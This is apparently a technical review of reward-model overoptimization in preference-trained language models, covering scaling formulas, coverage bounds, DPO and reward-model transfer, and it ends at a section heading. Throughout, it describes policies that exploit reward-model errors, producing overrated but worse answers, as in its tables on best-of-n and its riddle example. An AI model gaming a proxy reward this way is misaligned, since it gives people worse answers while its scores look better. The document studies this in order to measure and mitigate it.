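|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 5 | – | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.39 |

The gain from best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. Drawing 3,000 samples would raise the divergence to about 7 nats and lower the gain to 0.72. The gain's return to zero at 16 nats is mostly theoretical, since reaching that divergence would take about 24 million samples. The dashes mark divergences that would take 200 billion or more. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 0.90 at 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

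The reinforcement learning formula is more sensitive to β than the best-of-n formula. If β drops by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to about 7 nats and its height rises from 0.80 to 1.07. The reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 to 106 nats and rises from 0.90 to 1.55, because β appears in an exponent in the expression for that peak. A small error in estimating β therefore greatly changes the estimate of when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

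Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line extrapolates poorly, so a developer who only has the proxy score can't use these formulas to find the peak.

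### What changes the curve

Larger reward models gave a higher peak. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β declined as model size increased. Gao and colleagues take the decline as a sign that larger reward models are more robust when the policy leaves the range of the training data.

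More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced the later fall, though the pattern was less regular. Fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A reward model that gives both responses in every pair the same score has an average loss of 0.693. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the loss on unseen pairs was 0.686, and after four passes over the same comparisons it was still 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons took the same number of training steps as those four passes, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and led to a clearly better gold reward after optimization, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than more training on old ones. Large reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they improved noticeably, although Gao and colleagues warn that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this.

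The researchers also found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with equal loss on unseen pairs would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. The unseen pairs came from the same prompts and the same policy as the training pairs, so the result is little evidence of how a reward model would perform when scoring answers to a new kind of prompt.

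Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the same reward model faster, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

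The optimization method mattered more. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. In best-of-n the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward, which increases the divergence without adding optimization. KL divergence is therefore a good scale for comparing the amount of optimization in runs of one method, but not between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

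The finding that most challenges common practice is that, in these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given divergence but didn't improve the gold reward. The penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same gold-reward curve, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping early. It can still be a convenient way to stop a run. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, and this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

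### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left the role of data size without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, starting from a simplified mathematical model. It has a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The preference data consist of M comparisons, and whoever selects the pairs has no information about the rewards or about the prompt that will come up later. The policy may use the data in any way it likes, but it must stay within K nats of a starting policy whose choices are unrelated to reward. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

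σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL divergence. A policy that ignores rewards gets a normally distributed reward, so by a standard inequality, any policy within K nats of it gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average suit the new prompt. The labels carry no information about responses outside the data, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. At best the policy can pick the highest of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing a response outside the data. Random label errors can't raise this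 limit, so it also holds for noisy comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain of the same order as the bound if someone picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair among them. For large datasets and a fixed p, the bound exceeds what is achievable by a factor of at most about √2. They recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM). With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 8.7 nats, roughly best-of-16,000, and allowing more divergence can't raise the bound.

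Of the formula's parameters, p comes closest to describing narrow data. Aouad and colleagues present it as a stylized measure of how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap, and therefore how well comparisons made for one prompt help with another. In the next table, p falls tenfold at each step, with 300,000 comparisons and no binding limit on KL divergence.

| p | Suitable responses in the data (2pM) | Limit from the data (nats) | Bound on the gain |
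|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 8.70 | 4.17σ |
| 0.001 | 600 | 6.40 | 3.58σ |
| 0.0001 | 60 | 4.11 | 2.87σ |
| 0.00001 | 6 | 1.95 | 1.97σ |
| 0.000001 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.97σ |

As long as the data contain many suitable responses, a tenfold fall in p removes log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats and lowers the bound only slightly. The first tenfold fall lowers it by 14%, while the last halves it. If the developer allows only 4 nats of divergence, the bound stays at 2.83σ until p drops below about 0.00009, because the divergence is the tighter limit until then. Since p and M appear only as a product, ten times as many comparisons would exactly offset a tenfold fall in p.

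That last consequence is hard to apply to real datasets. The formula uses the same p for every response and prompt, so it can't represent a dataset that covers software thoroughly but doesn't cover medicine, where more comparisons about software might not help with medical questions.

The bound also stops rising once K exceeds the limit from the data, but it never falls. The gold reward could level off or drop beneath this bound, because an imperfect proxy can lead a policy to do worse than the data allow. The formula therefore accounts for the weak form of Goodhart's law but not the strong one.

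### Testing the data formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They took 1,000 prompts that people typed into Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For each prompt, they sampled 600 responses from a fixed policy and split them into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n.

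They fitted these peaks with a + b√(log M), where a and b are free constants. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten dataset sizes, compared with 80% for growth with √M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the formula explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than these figures suggest, because log M without the root explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only runs from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies but couldn't separate the two formulas for the smallest. The experiment does establish that returns diminish steeply, since each tenfold increase in data adds a similar or slightly smaller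 amount of gold reward. Because the fit has two free constants, it tests the shape of the growth but not the height that the theory predicts, and nobody measured p. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normally distributed, since all four prompts the researchers examined had a longer tail of bad answers.

The fits use only the peak for each dataset size, so they don't estimate whether the gold reward declines after it, or how quickly. The largest n, 8,192, corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. The second optimization method reweighted the same pool of responses according to the exact optimum under a KL penalty, so no run changed a policy's weights. Gao and colleagues' study remains the better source for a measured decline under reinforcement learning.

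Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding whole prompts, each with its 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. They trained in batches of 600 comparisons and passed over the data once, so the smallest dataset gave a single update of the proxy's weights and the largest gave 500. The improvement with M therefore combines the effects of more comparisons, more prompts and more training, and the experiment can't show how much narrow data matters on its own. Isolating that effect would require spreading a fixed number of comparisons over few or many prompts.

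### Broad prompts and labels that match

Neither study tested a narrow range of subjects. Gao and colleagues drew their prompts from a broad range of instructions. In Aouad and colleagues' data, 32.5% of the training prompts and 33.6% of the test prompts were about coding, and the other labeled topics also had similar shares in both sets. The proxies were tested on new prompts, but of the same kinds as those used in training. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured thus occurred under fairly favorable conditions, with broad prompts and up to 90,000 comparisons. It is reasonable to expect narrower data to do worse, but these curves don't show by how much.

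In both designs the labels match the gold model by construction, except in some runs where Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to it. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the growth with M kept roughly the same shape. But such errors fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal scores and favor no particular kind of answer, so they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. An AI judge that consistently prefers confident or lengthy answers makes errors that favor the same kinds of answers each time, and neither study tested labels with that kind of bias.

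The gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked one about a pothole that lets water through and damages passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages, but the example shows that a higher gold score does not always mean a better answer by human standards. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work.

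They also warn that their setting might not transfer to human labels because reward models resemble one another. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so a proxy could share the gold model's mistakes and seem more accurate than it would if a person judged it. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families, but they still used a reward model as the standard.

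### Optimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on preference pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on the formula for the exact optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), with β now the penalty coefficient again. Solved for the score, the formula gives

r = β log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt,

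where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the response under the new and the starting policy. The constant doesn't affect the usual training loss, so a developer can put β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward model's score in that loss and adjust the policy itself until it fits the labels.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these algorithms overoptimize even though they compute no proxy reward for new responses. The researchers trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven values of β and three methods. DPO uses the logistic loss, which always rewards a slightly wider gap between the preferred and the rejected response. SLiC stops rewarding the gap once it passes a fixed size, and IPO penalizes any departure from a target gap. GPT-4 compared each policy's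 summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with loose limits on divergence often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size hardly mattered, but they kept the reward model the same as the policy grew. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy improves the reward model too.

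Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine which formula describes it. GPT-4's judgment is also a weaker standard than a gold model that supplied the training labels. People supplied the labels here, so some of the decline could reflect a difference between their taste and GPT-4's. This difference is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar curve with human judges on the same kind of summaries.

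Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether policies write better summaries when they rank preference pairs more accurately. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and the weak correlation for IPO disappeared among policies of the same size. A developer who tracked only this accuracy would not have noticed that the summaries were getting worse.

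## What a narrow preference set leaves undetermined

Neither of the gold-model studies restricted the subjects of its prompts, so the claim that narrow preference data lead to failure rests partly on an argument. It has four premises:

1. The preference pairs do not fix the scores of prompts and responses unlike those in the pairs.
2. Training fills the gap according to the reward model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some of the rules that fit the data rather than others, and the result can differ from people's judgment.
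3. Optimization moves the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.
4. The losses from these errors outweigh the gains from optimization.

### Weightings that fit equally well

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a × informativeness + b × length. In every training pair, the preferred response is one unit more informative and one unit longer than the other. The score gap is then always a + b, so the training loss depends only on this sum. If one response in a new pair is one unit more informative but one unit shorter than the other, the score gap is a − b, which the training pairs do not determine.

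| a | b | Chance that the preferred response wins, training pairs | Chance that the short, informative response wins, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| −1 | 3 | 88% | 2% |

All five weightings have the same loss on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs of the same kind, so collecting more of these pairs doesn't help to choose between them. If judges choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, 1,000 labels determine a + b with a standard error of about 0.1, and 100,000 labels reduce it to about 0.01, but neither number of labels constrains a − b. A developer who knows about this uncertainty could greatly reduce it with a few pairs of the new kind. One label in favor of the short, informative response is 7.4 times as likely if a = 2 and b = 0 as it is if a = 0 and b = 2, and three such labels are about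 400 times as likely.

How much information would a reward model need if nothing carried over from one case to another? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound for agents that pursue a fixed objective without limit. The simplest version of their result can also describe a chat system. Let there be L equally likely prompts, let a share p of all possible responses be acceptable, and let the acceptability of one response reveal nothing about any other. If the top-scoring response is to be acceptable with a probability of at least V, where V is larger than p, the reward model must contain at least

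L × [V log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p))]

bits of information about the true rewards. For p = 1% and V = 50%, the bracket equals 2.3 bits. A preference label on a given pair supplies at most one bit, so a million prompts would require at least 2.3 million labels.

This calculation leaves out generalization, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with identical rewards within a group and unrelated rewards between groups. They argue that the requirement would stay large because an agent can usually reach similar outcomes in the same circumstances. Their argument applies to similar answers to one prompt, but not to lessons that carry over between prompts. If the million prompts fell into 1,000 groups that each needed only one lesson, the requirement would drop to 2,300 bits.

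Leike and colleagues based their research agenda on the assumption that systems can generalize well enough to learn people's intentions with sufficient accuracy. They reasoned that most humans learn what others want, and that machine learning had already captured other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. They considered poor performance outside the training distribution a relevant problem, but not one that contradicted the assumption. This is a fair defense of reward models in general, but it gives less support to those trained on a narrow dataset, which may lack the examples that the assumption requires.

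### How training fills the gap

Training still produces one weighting. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the network represents the corresponding feature. If both weights start at zero and the network represents informativeness and length equally strongly, they grow together to a = b = 1, and the model gives each response in the new pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

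If the network represents length twice as strongly as informativeness, the weight on length also grows twice as fast, so length contributes four times as much to the score. Then a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, and the short, informative response has only a 23% chance of winning. If the network represents length half as strongly as informativeness, the chance is 77%. The preference pairs are the same in all three cases.

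Pretraining, the language model's initial training on text, could make this bias an advantage, because that text includes people praising, criticizing and correcting one another. If the reward model already represents informativeness strongly and length weakly, training will favor the right weighting, and a modest number of pairs may be enough. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their reward models improved clearly with 8,000 comparisons on a broad range of instructions, which would be very few if a model had to learn about each kind of instruction separately.

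However, those reward models were tested on new prompts of familiar kinds. Pretraining may also produce strong representations of length, layout or a confident tone, which are easy to detect in text. Pretraining could therefore help or hurt, and only measuring style bias and transfer to new subjects can show how well it makes up for a narrow preference set.

### A formal measure of coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give coverage a precise definition. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For each pair, let x be the vector of differences between the features of the two responses, and let Σ be the average of the matrices xxᵀ over all n pairs. This matrix records which differences judges compared, and how often. If u is a difference that the reward model will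 have to score later, the error in the estimated score gap is, up to a constant, at most

√(d/n) × √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The left factor falls as the number of pairs grows. The right factor measures coverage and is large if the training pairs rarely differed in the direction of u.

Suppose that the more informative response is shorter in a share s of the pairs and longer in the rest. For a new comparison in which the more informative response is shorter, the coverage factor is 1/√s. It is 1.4 if s is half, 10 if s is 1%, and 100 if s is one in 10,000. Reaching the same precision at s = 1% as at s = 1 therefore takes 100 times as many pairs, because only one pair in 100 involves this trade-off. At s = 0 the factor is infinite, and no number of pairs is enough.

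Under this definition, a response that no judge has seen can have good coverage if judges have compared other responses that differ in the same features. A dataset with varied prompts can have poor coverage if the same features always occur together. To find the coverage of a whole policy, Zhu and colleagues average the features of its responses over prompts and subtract a reference vector, since only differences matter. Their proof would also work if these prompts differed from the training prompts, so the measure can represent a shift in prompts as well as in responses, as long as the features describe both sets of prompts.

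The formula also separates missing coverage from a shortage of data. If the pairs contain every relevant difference but are few, collecting ten times as many of the same kind will cut the error by about two thirds. More pairs won't reduce the uncertainty in the score for a difference that never occurs in them.

More pairs also overcome random label errors. Aouad and colleagues prove that if noisy judges compare every pair of responses in a growing set, the expected gap in gold reward between the response that wins most often and the best one tends to zero. If the labels share a bias, more pairs only narrow the reward model's estimate around the wrong weight. Even perfect labels don't make up for comparisons missing from the dataset.

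### One overrated response in a thousand

A reward model can be almost entirely correct and still fail under optimization. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses to a prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 responses exactly right but gives the top score of 1 to the remaining response, which is worthless. Its average error is only 0.1% of the scale, and it ranks 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

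Best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever at least one of the n draws is worthless, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the truly best of the n draws, whose quality averages n/(n + 1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a worthless response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
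| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at 31 draws. Beyond about 690, the selected response is worse on average than a single random one.

The direction of the error is crucial. If one response in 1,000 were perfect and wrongly scored 0, the average error would be the same, but best-of-1,000 would still return responses with an average quality of about 0.999. Missing coverage alone doesn't determine the direction. A reward model could underrate everything unfamiliar, in which case the policy would stay with familiar responses and the premise about overrated responses would be false. But if the model overrates some unfamiliar responses and underrates others, selection keeps the overrated ones.

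### When low error gives low regret

The example shows why a low average error does not guarantee low regret, the true reward lost by using the chosen policy instead of the best available one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this gap for a single prompt. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. For a new policy π, a standard inequality limits the average size of the error on its responses to

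√(C × ε²),

where C is the average of π/π₀ over the responses that π produces. C equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that used to be rare. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a response by at most n, so C is at most n and the error can reach √(n × ε²).

Huang and colleagues' guarantee limits the regret of best-of-n to the sum of two terms. The first falls in proportion to 1/n, since more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second is √(n × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, and it rises with n. They also prove that regret can grow as fast as the second term, up to logarithmic factors, even if good responses are not rare. For example, if one response in n has an error of size ε√n and all others have none, the mean squared error is ε², and best-of-n draws such a response about 63% of the time.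 This is a worst case built separately for each n, so the regret of any particular reward model may grow more slowly.

Low error leads to low regret if the starting policy produces good responses often enough and the developer chooses n, the number of draws, well. Suppose the best policy makes no response more than ten times as likely as the starting policy does. Then setting n somewhat above ten keeps regret to about √(10 × ε²), ignoring constants and a logarithm. With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

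Without such a limit on every response, the guarantee for best-of-n is weaker. Even with the best choice of n, worst-case regret falls only as ε^(2/3), so a tenfold reduction in ε lowers it by a factor of 4.6. Huang and colleagues give another selection method whose regret falls in proportion to ε, and prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. In one of their experiments, which used a public reward model and grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then declined as n grew, while their method avoided the decline.

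"Coverage" in their analysis means how often the starting policy produces the responses that a good policy would give. This matches the coverage of the preference pairs if the pairs come from the starting policy and from similar prompts. The pairs in a narrow dataset may not, and then a low error on those pairs is weak evidence about ε on the prompts that users send.

### What a KL limit leaves open

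In the example, a KL limit of about 2.5 nats would stop best-of-n near its peak, but it would also allow other policies that do much worse. A policy that returns a worthless, overrated response 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats from the original policy. This failure doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, since no score in the example is wrong by more than 1.

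C is much more sensitive to the change. It is 10.8 for this policy, which gives a bound of √(10.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.10, almost exactly the policy's actual average error. Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, instead of the KL divergence. They cite an earlier proof that the exact optimum under a KL penalty can miss the best possible guarantee at every setting of the penalty. That is a worst-case result, and a KL limit may still work well if large errors are rare and the optimizer doesn't concentrate on them.

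### Why a pessimistic estimate can succeed

Zhu and colleagues use four responses to show how a single wrong label can make ordinary reward-model training fail. Suppose their features are citing an invented source, which lowers the true reward by 1, and adding an example, which raises it by 0.1.

| Response | True reward |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0 |
| Plain, with an example | 0.1 |
| Invented source | −1 |
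| Invented source, with an example | −0.9 |

All but one of the n training pairs compare the two responses that cite an invented source, one with an example and one without, so the data show that an example helps slightly. The remaining pair compares the invented source without an example against the plain response. The plain response's true reward is higher by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the judge has a 27% chance of choosing the invented source.

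If the judge prefers an answer that cites an invented source, ordinary training gives invented sources a positive weight, because that weight makes the recorded label most likely. A policy that maximizes the learned reward then cites an invented source and loses at least 1 point. Adding more of the common pairs doesn't fix this. Zhu and colleagues prove that average regret stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons greater than 1.

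Pessimistic estimation penalizes uncertainty. It scores each policy by the lowest reward implied by any set of weights reasonably consistent with the labels, then chooses the policy with the highest score. With the plain response as the reference, the coverage factor for an example is about 1, so its penalty shrinks as 1/√n. The coverage factor for an invented source is about √n, which cancels the gain from more data, so its penalty doesn't shrink. The pessimistic policy's regret therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n. The policy can find the best response, plain with an example, even though no pair contains that response.

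If the true weights are among those considered, a policy's pessimistic value never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has at least as high a pessimistic value as the best policy, so its regret can't exceed the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values. This bound doesn't depend on uncertainty about bad responses, so the dataset only needs to cover what the best policy does.

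Pessimism prevents losses from overrated responses but doesn't supply the missing comparisons. If informativeness and length rise together in every pair, a short, informative response carries an unlimited penalty relative to the responses in the data, so the pessimistic policy avoids it even if it is best. The guarantee also assumes known features and a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and their error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that more data doesn't remove. They consider penalties that keep the policy close to the original a practical approximation, but the later result on KL penalties shows that it can fail.

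### Whether the errors outweigh the gains

Some optimization can help even when a reward model overrates some responses. In the example with one overrated response in 1,000, every n from 2 to about 690 improved on a single draw. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within that limit and some level of optimization pressure give a better result than the best policy chosen without any information. The law requires only that the policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in true value.

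The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't establish whether a particular reward model is one, how large the gain would be, or how much optimization pressure is right. A narrow dataset therefore need not make the policy worse. Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends on how far the developer optimizes, and the safe range depends on errors that may be too rare to notice. If a share q of responses is worthless and overrated, quality under best-of-n peaks near n = 1/√q, which is about 10 when q is one in 100 and about 316 when it is one in 100,000. When q is one in 1,000, a test on 200 random pairs would show no mistakes about two thirds of the time.

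## Transfer to new prompts, subjects and languages

Preference pairs about one subject don't determine how a reward model scores answers about another, but pretraining may still lead it to score them correctly. Researchers test this by training a reward model on one set of prompts and evaluating it on another. Most report pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. A few also optimize a policy against the transferred reward model and check whether the policy's responses improve. The two tests can give different results, because optimization leads the policy to produce more responses that the reward model scores too highly, while a random sample of pairs may contain few of them.

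### New subjects under the same standard

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained reward models on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The 6.7-billion-parameter model matched labelers' choices on 66.5% of the pairs of summaries, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 62.4%. Labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the larger model predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have.

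Their policy also transferred. The researchers optimized it only on Reddit posts, then had it summarize news articles. Labelers rated its summaries on a seven-point scale almost as highly as those of a similar-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries, although the policy's summaries were only about half as long. But the reward model never scored a news summary during this training, so the policy had no opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors on news.

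Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested much larger changes. They assembled 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training the reward model and a different one for testing it. Most of the shifts are extreme, such as a move from cooking to mathematics or from easy problems to hard ones. The reward model was a version of LLaMA-30B, an open-weight language model. After training only on Python programming tasks, it chose the right answer in 84% of pairs about US history, which was 87% of the accuracy the researchers could get by training on history pairs directly. That share was 96% when they moved from normal Python to an invented version with altered syntax.

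The better answer is clearer in these pairs than in most human comparisons, because ChatGPT wrote many of the rejected answers under instructions to fail the task subtly.

### What the reward model had learned

To find out what had carried over, Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a baseline that had no preference training. The baseline always picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable under the pretrained language model. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline's. The reward model chose the same response as the baseline in 70% of the test pairs, but it chose the response that followed the instructions in only 66%.

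This matters when the right answer is not the predictable one. Clymer and colleagues built a second group of shifts, called probing, to separate instruction-following from qualities that usually accompany it. Some prompts give an instruction and mention a $100 payment for disobeying it. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often scored the disobedient answer higher. Other prompts deliberately request a wrong answer, and reward models still favored the correct one. They also favored some common human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

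Clymer and colleagues doubt that the reward model uses perplexity itself as the cue. If it had learned to do so from the training pairs, it should share more of the baseline's mistakes when low perplexity more reliably marks the better answer in those pairs, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest that pretraining makes some features more prominent, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, and that the reward model relies on these, though they call their evidence weak. On either explanation, the model's inductive bias produced both the successes and the failures.

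Larger models transferred better across extreme shifts but, on average, no better across probing shifts. They also shared more of the baseline's mistakes. Results at one size predicted results at another fairly well, with a correlation of 0.95 between the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models. Developers may therefore be able to find some of these failures in small models, with less compute.

Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 varied shifts, some extreme and some probing, on which ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly. They compared seven methods on this set, and the best was Mass Mean Shift, which takes its score from a direction in the language model's internal representations. Even this method was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. Since the researchers picked difficult cases, that fraction doesn't estimate how often transfer fails in ordinary use. For a developer choosing between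 ordinary fine-tuning and Mass Mean Shift, accuracy on familiar pairs would have been a misleading guide to transfer. When training and test pairs came from the same dataset, ordinary fine-tuning was right 94% of the time and Mass Mean Shift 86%, but after a shift Mass Mean Shift did better on average.

### Changing the prompts or the responses

GENIES usually changes prompts and responses together. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used machine translation to change them separately. They first tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project for building chat models, on Stiennon and colleagues' English summary comparisons. They then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

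| Translated part | Pair accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses made the reward model less accurate and less well calibrated, while translating the prompts had little effect on accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the reward model is and how often it is right. If it gives the preferred response an 80% chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, about 80 of those predictions should be correct.

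LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. This suggests that the reward model scores a summary largely without reference to the text it summarizes, so the result may not be evidence of robustness. When they scrambled the responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and confidence fell to match only when the scrambling was heavy. The reward model was thus most overconfident about somewhat unfamiliar responses, which an optimized policy would probably produce before it produced nonsense.

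The quantity −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), computed from the scores alone, is a weak warning signal for shifted pairs. It is higher for a random translated pair than for a random English one about 77% of the time when the prompt and responses are both translated, and 63% of the time when only the prompt is. Guessing would give 50%. The weakness is unsurprising, because training does not fix the overall level of the scores.

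The study covers one reward model, and translation may have blurred real differences between summaries. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used more natural shifts to compare ordinary reward models with those implied by policies trained with DPO. To shift the prompts, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news. To shift the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback but had versions of Llama 3 write new responses, which GPT-4 labeled. The implied reward model was less accurate than the ordinary one under both shifts.

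In a broader comparison, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested them on five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the ordinary reward model won in 52% of experiments, close to chance. On the other datasets it won in more than 90%. The implied model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. That drop is modest, but a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would have seen little difference between the two models.

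Lin and colleagues also tested the reward models in iterative DPO, where a reward model labels new responses from the current policy and the policy then trains on those labels. The prompts at this stage were different from those used to train the reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, their 2-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% after the initial DPO training. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implied one. Both reward models remained useful on new prompts, but two rounds are too few to find a point where quality starts to fall.

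### Reusing a reward model in another language

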